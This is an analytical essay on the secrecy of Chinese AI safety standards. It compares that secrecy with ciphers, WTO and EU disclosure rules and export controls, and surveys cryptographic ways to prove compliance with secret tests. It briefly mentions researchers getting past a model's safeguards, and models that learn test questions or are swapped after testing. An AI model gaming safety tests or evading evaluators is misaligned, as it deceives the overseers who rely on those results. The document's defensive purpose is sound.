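Some closed systems look more secure than they are because nobody has studied them in public. East Germany used a secret cipher called T-310 for government communications and had about 3,800 T-310 machines in service in 1989. According to *Weak Keys and Cryptanalysis of a Cold War Block Cipher* (2019), nobody published an attack on it for more than 40 years, until 2018. Few outsiders could have tried to break it while East Germany existed, and few had much reason to afterwards. Spies who break a cipher don't publish the attack either. Murgatroyd said that ETSI knew of no attacks on TETRA, but accepted that an intelligence agency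 would not have told it about one.

Skipjack, SM4 and so far TEA3 have survived publication, while TEA1 failed because its designers had weakened it on purpose. Secrecy hid the weakness, but the export controls that motivated it were public knowledge. Although this is a very small sample, it suggests asking who had both the motive and the influence to weaken a closed AI standard. For the Chinese standards, the obvious candidates are the companies that helped write them, which had objected to the limit on foreign foundation models before it disappeared from the public draft of GB/T 45654.

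### From ciphers to AI safety tests

The case for publishing an AI safety rule but keeping its test questions secret resembles Kerckhoffs's principle, with the rule as the cipher's design and the questions as the key. The comparison is useful, but it fails in several respects.

Users choose keys at random, so an attacker who knows the design learns nothing about the key. Test questions, however, follow from the rule they test. A developer who reads that a model must refuse to explain bomb-making can write a thousand requests like the examiner's without seeing any of them. The Skipjack reviewers could calculate how much protection an 80-bit key gives, but nobody can do the same for a secret question bank. A regulator can still measure how much less useful the bank has become by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the results. If a model gives safe answers to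 97% of the old questions and 80% of the new ones, it has probably learned the old ones.

Publishing the text also achieves less for an AI standard than for a cipher. Mathematicians can look for weaknesses in a cipher from its description alone. The description of an AI test shows which dangers it covers and how strict it is on paper, but researchers have to run the test on unsafe models to find out whether it catches them.

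An unpublished AI safety standard is also less likely to become public than a secret cipher. Meijer and colleagues argue that a cipher distributed in millions of devices will eventually stop being secret. A developer doesn't ship the safety standard with its AI model, so nobody can recover the standard by taking the model apart, even if the weights are public. Someone with a copy would have to disclose it.

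A foreign intelligence service that wanted GB/T 45652 could probably get it from one of the 28 organisations that drafted it. Meijer and colleagues note that ETSI's restrictions hindered scientists more than criminals or spies, who don't mind breaking an agreement. Similarly, making an AI standard hard to obtain delays academics who want to criticise it in public but doesn't stop its most determined adversaries from reading it.

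The principle is therefore most useful for asking a regulator whether the assessment would still be reliable if the standard leaked. If it would, the regulator can't defend the secrecy as necessary for safety. Otherwise, the assessment depends on everyone who has seen the standard keeping it secret. The exception is material that is dangerous in itself, such as the answer keys for biological weapons tests.

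### Disclosure duties at the World Trade Organization

Governments that want to read a foreign standard may also have a legal claim to see it. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, sets disclosure duties for product rules. It calls mandatory rules "technical regulations" and voluntary ones "standards".

| | Mandatory rules | Voluntary standards |
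|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The government | The standards body, under a code of good practice that governments must make central bodies follow |
| Early notice | Notification to other WTO members, if the rule departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade | A work programme at least every six months |
| Draft | Copies for other governments on request, with reasonable time to comment | Copies for any interested party on request, with at least 60 days to comment |
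| Final text | Prompt publication, or access by other means | Prompt publication, and copies on request |
| Start date | A reasonable interval after publication, except in urgent cases | No rule |

Chinese law sets a publication deadline only for mandatory standards, but the WTO code requires standards bodies to publish voluntary standards promptly too, and any interested party in a member country can ask for a copy. However, the agreement doesn't define "promptly" or require a translation, and it lets standards bodies charge a fee as long as foreigners and locals pay the same. If China had a printed edition of GB/T 45652 on sale within a few weeks, it could argue that it had complied.

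China has followed the more open route for at least one mandatory AI standard, on labelling AI-generated content. TC260 opened the draft for comment for 60 days, from 14 September to 13 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard*.

Two limits weaken a foreign government's claim to the 2025 texts. First, the agreement covers products but not services, and GB/T 45654 is expressly about generative AI services. A separate WTO agreement on services has its own publication duty, but China could dispute whether that duty covers a voluntary standard. Second, a security exception lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The words "it considers" leave much of that decision to the member.

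Cromer thought that China might have been able to defend WAPI under a similar clause, the security exception in the WTO's main agreement on goods, although its other defences looked weak. No ruling had interpreted the clause at the time. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review some uses of the exception, but that case concerned restrictions on transit, not a refusal to disclose information.

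A security purpose alone doesn't take a rule outside the agreement. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, recounts that India argued some of its digital rules fell outside it because they served security. The United States replied that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of a technical regulation, so rules with that aim must still comply.

Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products that WTO members had raised in the responsible committee by the summer of 2025. China had to answer 19 of them, more than any other member. Between 2017 and the end of November 2025, members raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times, and Lachmann found no sign that China was willing to change either. In mid-2026 the WTO's services council was still reviewing complaints about Chinese cybersecurity measures, according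 to Third World Network.

The United States complained that a draft Chinese standard on vehicle cybersecurity, which China called voluntary, would become a requirement in practice. China's GB/T standards on generative AI gain their force in much the same way, through the registration procedure. In the AI dispute that Lachmann examines, however, it was China that objected to a foreign measure, the European Union's AI Act, at first on eight points. The EU explained its law but made little visible change in response.

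A government can therefore usefully ask for a text in the committee, but is unlikely to force its release there. A government that loses a formal dispute can leave the case undecided by appealing to a body that no longer functions. China gave way on WAPI within about five months, under pressure from three American cabinet-level officials and a chip maker it needed. Years of complaints in the committee have achieved much less on encryption.

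### European standards for sale

In Europe, the usual obstacle to reading a standard has been its price. CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, claim copyright in their standards, and their national members sell copies. Some of these standards are harmonised, meaning that the European Commission requested them to support a law. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

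In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards connected with EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused on copyright grounds and saw no overriding public interest in disclosure (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so the rule of law and the principle of openness create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) responds that the judgment leaves the standards bodies' copyright intact. The case was about access to documents that an EU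 institution holds, and it did not create a general right to reprint them.

A fee restricts access much less than secrecy does. A rival company, a newspaper or a foreign laboratory can buy the standard, check a manufacturer's claim against it and quote any clause the manufacturer broke. The cost mostly keeps out people who have no budget or want to consult many standards, including many researchers and campaigners who might otherwise check such claims.

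The Court looked at the standards' legal effect, even though manufacturers are formally free to ignore them. Chinese authorities are not bound by its reasoning, but that reasoning would favour free access to GB/T 45654, since companies must meet its requirements to register their services. In Europe, harmonised standards under the AI Act will have the same kind of legal effect as the toy standards, so the public should be able to read them for free too.

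## Export controls: published lists, unpublished decisions and checks abroad

Outsiders can usually read the rules on export controls but not the decisions officials take under them, whereas they can't read an unpublished standard at all. An export control forbids companies to send certain goods or technology abroad, or requires them to get a government licence first. Governments normally publish what they control, because companies can't obey a list they have never seen, but they rarely publish why they granted one application and refused another.

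The main purpose of export controls is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but states also use them for industrial and diplomatic ends, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament. The United States openly includes technological leadership among its aims. China has built up its own system since 2020 while criticising other countries' controls at the United Nations. In 2026 both governments turned their attention to AI models.

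### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Exporters need a licence for a restricted technology and can't export a prohibited one, as China Daily explained when the Ministry of Commerce revised the catalogue earlier.

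The magazine 南风窗 summarised the thresholds for AI in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of the first three conditions in the table, and an agent technology would be restricted if it met any one of the next three.

| Technology | Draft threshold | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model: training compute | At least 10^26 operations | An estimate, if the developer discloses enough |
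| Model: size | At least 2 trillion parameters | An exact count, if the weights are public |
| Model: ability | Among the ten best in the world | Depends on the ranking |
| Agent: planning | Splits a task into 20 or more steps with 80% accuracy, and 90% of the steps succeed | Depends on the test tasks |
| Agents working together | At least 60 at once, taking at most twice as long as one agent, with 85% consistency | Depends on the test tasks |
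| Agent: use of tools | At least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success in combining three or more | Depends on the test tasks |

The limits on compute and size can lead to different results for the same model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a fifth of the compute limit, but the model would still be restricted because of its size.

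南风窗 named three models above the size limit: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the limit but ranks among the world's top ten. But the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, which includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it is not exempt. Outsiders can therefore count the parameters of the exempt models but have to rely on Baidu's own figure for ERNIE 5.0.

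The percentages for agents are imprecise because 南风窗 doesn't name the tasks used to measure them. An agent that plans a holiday with 95% accuracy may reach 60% on a software project. If the final catalogue doesn't specify the tasks either, exporters and foreign readers will know the pass mark but not what the test contains, much as with GB/T 45654.

Other controls in the draft depend on a model's training data or use instead of its performance. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive grade, could not be exported, and one trained on "important data", the grade below, would need a licence. Exporting high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would also be prohibited. As with GB/T 45652, outsiders can't check whether a model meets the conditions on training data by testing it.

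### What counts as an export

The draft concerns the transfer of technology from China to other countries, so most foreign users of Chinese AI would notice no change. A ministry spokesperson said in published answers to journalists that the controls would not cover access through an API (a connection that lets other programs use a model), an app, a website or a subscription service, or a light version that runs on the user's own device. The controls would cover installing a restricted model on computers abroad, although a developer that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

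The controls treat open release similarly. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models developers have already released stay outside the controls, while future open releases qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry promises to issue more or less on application. But a developer would still have to apply, so the government would learn of a large open release before it happened and could stop it at that point. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

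The announcement also introduced a registration requirement, which took effect the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party, license it for use abroad, or let control of it pass to a foreign party. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Exporters must report the technology's sender and recipient, destination, use and expected value. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice, and the announcement sets no criteria for doing so.

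Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had gone through this procedure. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, reported that both had completed registration and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, told English readers that the companies had been cleared. Observers could easily take "cleared" to mean that the models had been found safe, but the registration form is about trade, and its main items don't include safety tests.

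The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the thresholds remain proposals, but the registration duty still applies.

### Precision and intent

The ministries published their draft on the day they announced it, and the spokesperson said that most of the listed technologies had specific technical indicators. TC260, by contrast, did not upload GB/T 45654 until 66 days after it was issued. Chinese authorities can evidently publish a detailed AI rule quickly when they want to. This counts against the idea that they treat everything about AI regulation as secret, and it makes the late standards harder to excuse.

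It is much weaker evidence that anyone deliberately hid the standards. A different part of the government issued them, and the Ministry of Commerce had a practical reason to hurry because exporters had to register from the first day.

The comparison also sets a draft catalogue against final standards, and the 2024 drafts of the standards were public too. It would be fairer to check whether the final catalogue is published promptly and in full. Earlier catalogues are available, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the whole catalogue as revised in July 2025 and links to archived copies of the Chinese text. So the contrast probably holds for final texts as well, but it may reflect how each office works more than what it wants foreigners to know.

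Even the export draft had a closed stage, and foreigners saw only the resulting text. According to 玉渊谭天, officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said some of the AI thresholds had changed from a version a few months earlier.

The list's purpose also limits what it can reveal about safety policy. 南风窗 traces the tighter rules partly to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. A list written to prevent such deals needs to identify valuable technology. Parameter counts serve that purpose reasonably well, but they don't measure whether a model is safe. The ministry cites safety as a reason for some entries, such as the ban on exporting AI that writes and alters malicious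 code, but an export ban doesn't specify how developers in China must control such AI.

### American licences and "is informed" letters

The United States also publishes detailed control lists. The Commerce Department decides most applications to export civilian goods with possible military uses, usually after consulting other departments. It may announce in advance whether it will presume refusal or consider each case on its merits. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires it to keep licensing files confidential unless it finds that disclosure would serve the national interest. A rival firm or foreign government can therefore read the rule and the stated policy without learning how the department applied them to a particular shipment.

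The stated policy can also change quickly. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the most powerful AI chip ever approved for such sales. McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, saw this as a loosening. Yet *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心 (2026), summarized the American export agency's report on 2025 as showing stricter licensing for China. Both could be true, since a year of refusals can end with one large exception. Outsiders can't learn from annual figures which applications officials refused or why.

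The "is informed" letter is a less public instrument. Under American export regulations, a company needs a licence if the Commerce Department informs it that an export carries an unacceptable risk, for instance that the goods will reach a foreign military. The department can do this by writing to a single company. The letter binds that company at once, even if no public rule covers the product, and competitors that received no letter may keep selling.

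Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022. It required a licence, with immediate effect, for sales of the A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The public learned of it five days later because Nvidia told its shareholders. A general rule on advanced chips followed on 7 October. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia again disclosed this to investors and said it expected the requirement to cost up to $5.5 billion.

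While such a letter is private, its final text is an unpublished requirement in the same sense as a withheld Chinese standard. The 42-day wait for the American rule was shorter than the 66-day wait for GB/T 45654, but the letter was binding throughout, while the Chinese standard took effect four months after its upload. By that measure, the American practice was less open. The department can defend the letters as a way to act quickly, because a public proposal would give buyers time to stock up. This justifies secrecy for the days or weeks until a letter has taken effect, but it is a poor reason for keeping the criteria private afterwards. Outsiders also learned of Nvidia's letters largely because the company is listed on a stock exchange, and a privately held AI company would have no shareholders' filing in which to report one.

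### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, only days after their release, according to the risk analysis firm RANE. The decision followed a report from Amazon that researchers had got round Mythos 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

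The ban lasted 24 days at most. The Shenzhen bulletin listed it among the week's American measures on 22 June and listed its withdrawal on 6 July. RANE's note cites news from 7 July but mentions only the ban, so a reader who relied on it would have thought the models were still banned.

RANE's account gives the date, the two models and the apparent reason. It gives no threshold, and it leaves out how reliably the researchers could defeat the safeguards, how dangerous the answers were and what Anthropic would have to fix. It is also unclear whether the department acted by letter or by another kind of order, and why it withdrew the ban. The withdrawal is evidence that the models became safer if Anthropic repaired the safeguards, but not if the department gave way to complaints from foreign customers. China's October draft is better in this respect because it gives a number that a developer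 can compare its model with.

The number has an American precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the weights were published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The United States thus went from a public threshold for models to an order about two named products. China, meanwhile, moved towards a threshold much like the one in the Biden rule.

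### Checks inside China

An export licence often depends on a promise about what the buyer will do with the goods. The Commerce Department sends officers to check whether buyers keep these promises, in visits it calls end-use checks. The officers ask to see the machine or chips, compare serial numbers with the export papers and look at what the buyer is using them for. These checks are one of the few established procedures by which American officials inspect Chinese companies in China.

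Under a 2004 understanding, American officers must ask China's Ministry of Commerce for permission to visit a Chinese factory. If the ministry agrees, it arranges the visit with the company, and Chinese officials come along. For long periods the ministry agreed to few visits or delayed them.

If the department can't complete a check, it may put the company on its Unverified List. The listing means that the department couldn't confirm that the company is a reliable recipient, not that it found wrongdoing. Exporters then can't use licence exemptions for that customer and must get a signed statement from it before shipping even goods that need no licence. In October 2022 the department added deadlines. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the department starts to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it starts to move the company to the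 Entity List, whose members generally can't receive American goods without a licence.

An unfinished check can sharply reduce a company's share price. In February 2022 the department put two subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that makes drugs for other companies, on the Unverified List, and WuXi's shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. One subsidiary came off the list that October, after a visit, and the other in December. About 25 Chinese companies left the list that month after successful checks, and another 27 in August 2023.

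The timing suggests that the deadlines worked. The Chinese ministry did not have to admit American officers, but refusing now hurt Chinese companies that wanted American goods, which gave them reason to press for a visit. Diplomacy may also have helped, since the removals of August 2023 came days before the American commerce secretary travelled to Beijing.

A deadline also makes refusals informative. Suppose 10 of 100 Chinese buyers pass their goods on to a forbidden user, and American officers ask to visit 20 buyers chosen at random. On average, two of the 20 will be offenders. If the ministry can delay those two visits indefinitely, the officers complete 18 checks, find nothing wrong and may conclude that diversion is rare. With a deadline, those two companies go on a public list. An innocent company can also be listed if the ministry is slow, so a listing is grounds for suspicion but not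 proof of diversion.

The need for consent still lets the host state control when a visit happens, which would matter more for AI than for machine tools. With a week's notice, a company would struggle to hide a machine the size of a bus, but it could delete or replace a model's weights in minutes. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre holds 10,000 chips of a certain type, but they would also need records the company couldn't alter to establish what it had trained on them last month.

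Checks also cover only the places inspectors think to visit. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, found that gaps in verification and after-sales servicing let Chinese chip factories keep restricted tools running, and that Chinese companies get around controls on AI chips by renting computing power through the cloud. An inspector could account for every chip in a company's Chinese warehouse while the company trained a model on rented chips in another country.

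China now has a counterpart to the Unverified List. SIPRI describes a "watch list" of foreign companies that failed to cooperate with Chinese checks on end users. China put 20 Japanese entities on it in 2026, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. European importers complained in 2025 that the Chinese ministry wanted a lot of information with licence applications, including photographs of production lines. Governments can use a verification system to punish a rival or to learn about its industry, and a state that agreed to AI inspections would have to consider both risks. Outsiders should be careful about treating a company's listing by either country as simply the result of a check.

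### Sharing safety evidence across borders

Export rules can also stop a developer from showing foreigners the evidence that its model is safe. A test score alone is unlikely to be controlled technology, but a foreign expert would want to examine the model's weights, the method testers used to defeat its safeguards, and any working cyberattack it produced, all of which might be controlled. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so a safety team with foreign members may need a licence to discuss its own results.

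Under the Chinese draft, a foreign institute could test a restricted model through an API without a licence. If it wanted the unreleased weights for a more reliable test, the developer would probably have to register the transfer now and get a licence once the catalogue takes effect. Cybersecurity evidence could be hardest to share. The draft would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws, and a realistic test of a model's hacking ability may use both.

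The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 raised a simpler version of this problem. If it had no exception for research, foreign testers couldn't check the reported weakness while the ban lasted. An allied government would then have had to trust the American government's statements that the danger existed and, later, that it was gone.

Both countries exempt information that is already public. American regulations don't control unclassified technology that anyone may obtain and pass on, such as a journal article or a file on an open website, or most research that scientists intend to publish. Special rules apply to some encryption software. The Chinese draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. Export controls therefore usually don't prevent a developer from sharing a safety report with people in any country once it has put the report online.

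A developer that wants to show a fuller report to one foreign laboratory in confidence gets no such exemption, because the report isn't public, yet an attester would need this kind of access. The rules favour either full publication, which may be reckless for a working exploit, or no disclosure abroad. A licence for named laboratories and specified types of evidence would remove most of this obstacle, and the automatic licences in China's draft are already a suitable form.

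Work on international standards needed its own exemption. When the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could still discuss technical proposals in committees that included Huawei, and some held back. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed them to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the permission to other listed companies and to some software. The permission covers less sensitive technology and certain encryption items, so a company couldn't use it to share the weights of an advanced model.

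The Chinese draft offers an automatic licence for taking part in international standard-setting, but a Chinese engineer's employer may still have to apply before sharing a restricted technology. The ministry also promises extra help for exchanges on rules and technology among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. These arrangements would let Chinese and foreign experts on the same committee discuss how to test a model, provided that the test contains nothing either government refuses to release. Neither arrangement would oblige China to publish its own standards.

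## Proving compliance without publishing the requirement

A standards body that refuses to release a requirement can still give outsiders evidence about it. Some of this evidence is mathematical, and some comes from people or machines that have had access to the requirement.

### Sealing a test with a commitment

A cryptographic commitment is a short code, published in advance, that lets others detect later changes to a secret document. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) compares it to a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the document inside and its owner can't swap it for another. People usually make one with a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make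 two files with the same code.

Suppose a standards body has 2,000 confidential questions about biological weapons and wants to test a company's model.

1. The body puts the questions, the grading rules and the pass mark in one file and adds a long random number, called the opening key.
2. It computes the hash of the file and publishes it somewhere with a date nobody can dispute, such as a newspaper.
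3. It runs the test and announces that the model refused 97% of the questions and passed.
4. A year later it gives the file and the key to an examiner whom both governments accept. The examiner computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the codes match, the body sealed this exact file before the test. It can't have removed the questions the model failed, or lowered the pass mark from 98% to 95% after seeing the score.

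The random number protects short secrets. If the body had hashed the pass mark, as a whole percentage, without a random number, an outsider could have hashed all 101 possibilities and found the match. A long text doesn't need this protection, because nobody can guess all of it. The SAC could have published a plain hash of GB/T 45652 on the day of issue without revealing any of the text. A researcher with a copy of the official file could then have confirmed in seconds that the copy was authentic.

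The matching codes don't show that the test was any good. A set of 2,000 blunt questions that every model refuses to answer can be sealed and opened just as easily as a demanding set. The codes also don't show that the body put these questions to the model, graded the answers fairly or kept the questions from the company. The examiner can read the questions, and can repeat the test if somebody kept a copy of the model, but outsiders then rely on the examiner's judgement.

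The body could also seal ten different tests and open only the most convenient one, so an agreement should allow only one commitment per test. Kroll and colleagues suggest that if the body refuses to open the file, an oversight authority could punish it and assume the worst about the contents, as American courts may when a party destroys evidence.

Cryptographic commitments are a mature technology and require very little computation, but they don't prevent an assessor from manipulating the random draw of questions. GB/T 45654 has the assessor draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank that may hold only 2,000. Suppose a model would answer 89% of the whole bank safely, just under the 90% pass mark. It would have about a 9% chance of passing on one honest draw. If the assessor secretly made 20 draws and reported the best, the chance would be 84%.

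Kroll and colleagues propose that a computer derive the whole draw from one random number, so that anyone with the bank can repeat it. Two parties that distrust each other can choose that number together. Each seals a number, then both open theirs and the computer combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as one party chose at random and kept its number secret. The parties could instead use the random numbers that NIST publishes, but some people distrust these because of the NSA's past influence on NIST's standards, and a Chinese assessor presumably would too.

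### Proving that a secret rule was applied

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the scheme that Kroll and colleagues describe, a decision-maker publishes separate cryptographic commitments to its rule, the facts of a case and its decision. It then proves that applying the rule to the facts gives that decision. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the rule, the facts or the decision. If a regulator uses the same commitment to its rule in every case, they also know that it judged every company by the same rule.

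*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies this idea to governments that obtain encrypted data under rules that may be secret. It proposes a record-keeping system that lets the public check that hidden records obey hidden rules. This is the cryptographic proposal closest to the problem of an unpublished safety requirement.

A regulator could also prove a single fact about the rule, such as that its pass mark is at least 90%, without revealing the exact figure. In the earlier example, when an observer learned that the standard was strict, their confidence in a model that had passed it rose from 76% to 93%. A proof about the pass mark would justify only part of that rise, because a standard with a high pass mark is still lax if its questions are easy.

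The rule has to be precise enough for a computer to apply. A program can check that a keyword library has 10,000 entries, but not whether a developer used a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data, as GB/T 45652 requires. A proof that graders marked 920 of 1,000 answers as safe doesn't show that the graders were right. Existing tools can easily handle arithmetic this simple, although no AI regulator seems to use them.

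### Proofs about large models

Proofs can also guard against a developer submitting a cautious model for testing and giving users a different one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which the provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights and then proves, without revealing the weights, that they produced a particular reply.

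These proofs have become much faster to produce. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for models about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), one H100 chip handled about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens took about nine seconds of chip time. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

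FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. That is far too much for every reply to every user, but practical for a safety test. GB/T 45654's checks on answers need at least 2,600 questions. If each question and its answer fit into 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce all the proofs in about seven hours. An outsider would have to download 49 gigabytes and could check everything on an ordinary computer in about 12 hours.

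The outsider would have to trust the software as well as the mathematics. The team proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

FlashProve's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Ordinary AI chips round their results in ways that vary with the workload, so the system replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that this version's first choice of token differs from the original's at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. A regulator should therefore test the whole-number version and require the company to serve it. Solberg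 adds that FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default, so a safety test would need its optional setting, which checks every token of a reply by a looser criterion.

Solberg's own system, Sable, which competes with FlashProve, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. The proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, when the user only wants to know which model is answering.

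Sampling requires even less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small part of it. An earlier system needed 388 seconds to prove the whole computation for a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the part revealed by the sampling method includes some of the model's weights.

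*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with secrecy and checks the model as companies actually run it. Its default settings target providers that cheat to save money, for example by substituting a cheaper model. These settings let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without detection, which is much too lenient for a safety check because a few words can turn a refusal into instructions. With a limit of 10%, the system needs 2,073 samples instead of 315 and uses about 6.6 times the resources.

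All these systems prove which model produced a reply, but not whether the reply is safe. If a model explained how to make a nerve agent, the proof would still be valid.

### Attesters and joint tests

Someone competent has to read a secret test to find out whether it is any good. An attester can do this under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion. The five experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher worked this way, but they had to rely partly on the NSA's own evaluation. A good agreement would therefore give the attester enough time to repeat the important work. It would also let the attester publish an unfavourable conclusion without the standards body's permission, because the body would otherwise block it.

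An attester can also work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that AI laws require "embedded evaluators with employee-like access". Such evaluators could watch how a company tests models it never releases. If the evaluators worked for a rival state, the company's government would suspect them of espionage, sometimes correctly.

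Joint testing does not require a single attester whom everyone trusts. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but they belong to allied governments, and neither represents the developer's country. An American and a Chinese institute could adapt the method. Each would write its own questions and publish a commitment to them. Both would then watch the same model answer both sets, and each would publish its own score. Neither would have to believe the other's score. If the model refused 97% of the dangerous requests in the Chinese set and 60% in the American set, both sides would know that the sets measured different things.

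Each institute would have to let the other see its questions during the test, or at least let the developer's machines process them. This exposure rules out the most dangerous questions and spoils the others for later tests. The two governments are not known to have run such a test. It needs no new technology, so the obstacle is mainly political.

### Computers that keep both sides' secrets

A secure computing environment is a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't look into. It could test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. The developer would send in encrypted weights, and the tester would send in encrypted questions. The chip would decrypt both, run the test and release only the score. It would also sign a statement identifying the program it had run, so both sides could check that it was the one they had agreed on.

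A score between 0 and 1,000 carries less than 10 bits of information, so one test would reveal very little about the questions or the weights. Grading is the harder problem, because people can't read the answers without seeing the secrets, so another program has to judge them inside the chip. If that program mistakes a polite refusal for a dangerous answer, nobody outside can see the mistake. The two sides would have to test the grading program beforehand on questions and models that both are willing to reveal.

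Chips with such protection are already on sale, but both sides have to trust the company that makes them. According to Song, the protection can fail through the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, or leaks through side channels such as power use. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), consider this reliance on the manufacturer a serious weakness between states, since only a few companies make the chips. China would probably not accept an American company's signature as proof that Chinese weights were safe from the American government.

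One response is to design the hardware openly. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) includes "mutually private evaluations" among the uses of such hardware. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that any chip built for verification would take six to ten years, and they expect an open design to take longer because governments would have to agree on it.

### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

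Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. When a state promises to dismantle its warheads, inspectors want to confirm that they are real, but the state can't let them learn the design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures an object's radiation and displays only a verdict, such as a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that either side could tamper with such a device. The inspector could use it to steal data, and the owner could make it accept harmless objects. A secure chip for AI tests could be misused in the same two ways.

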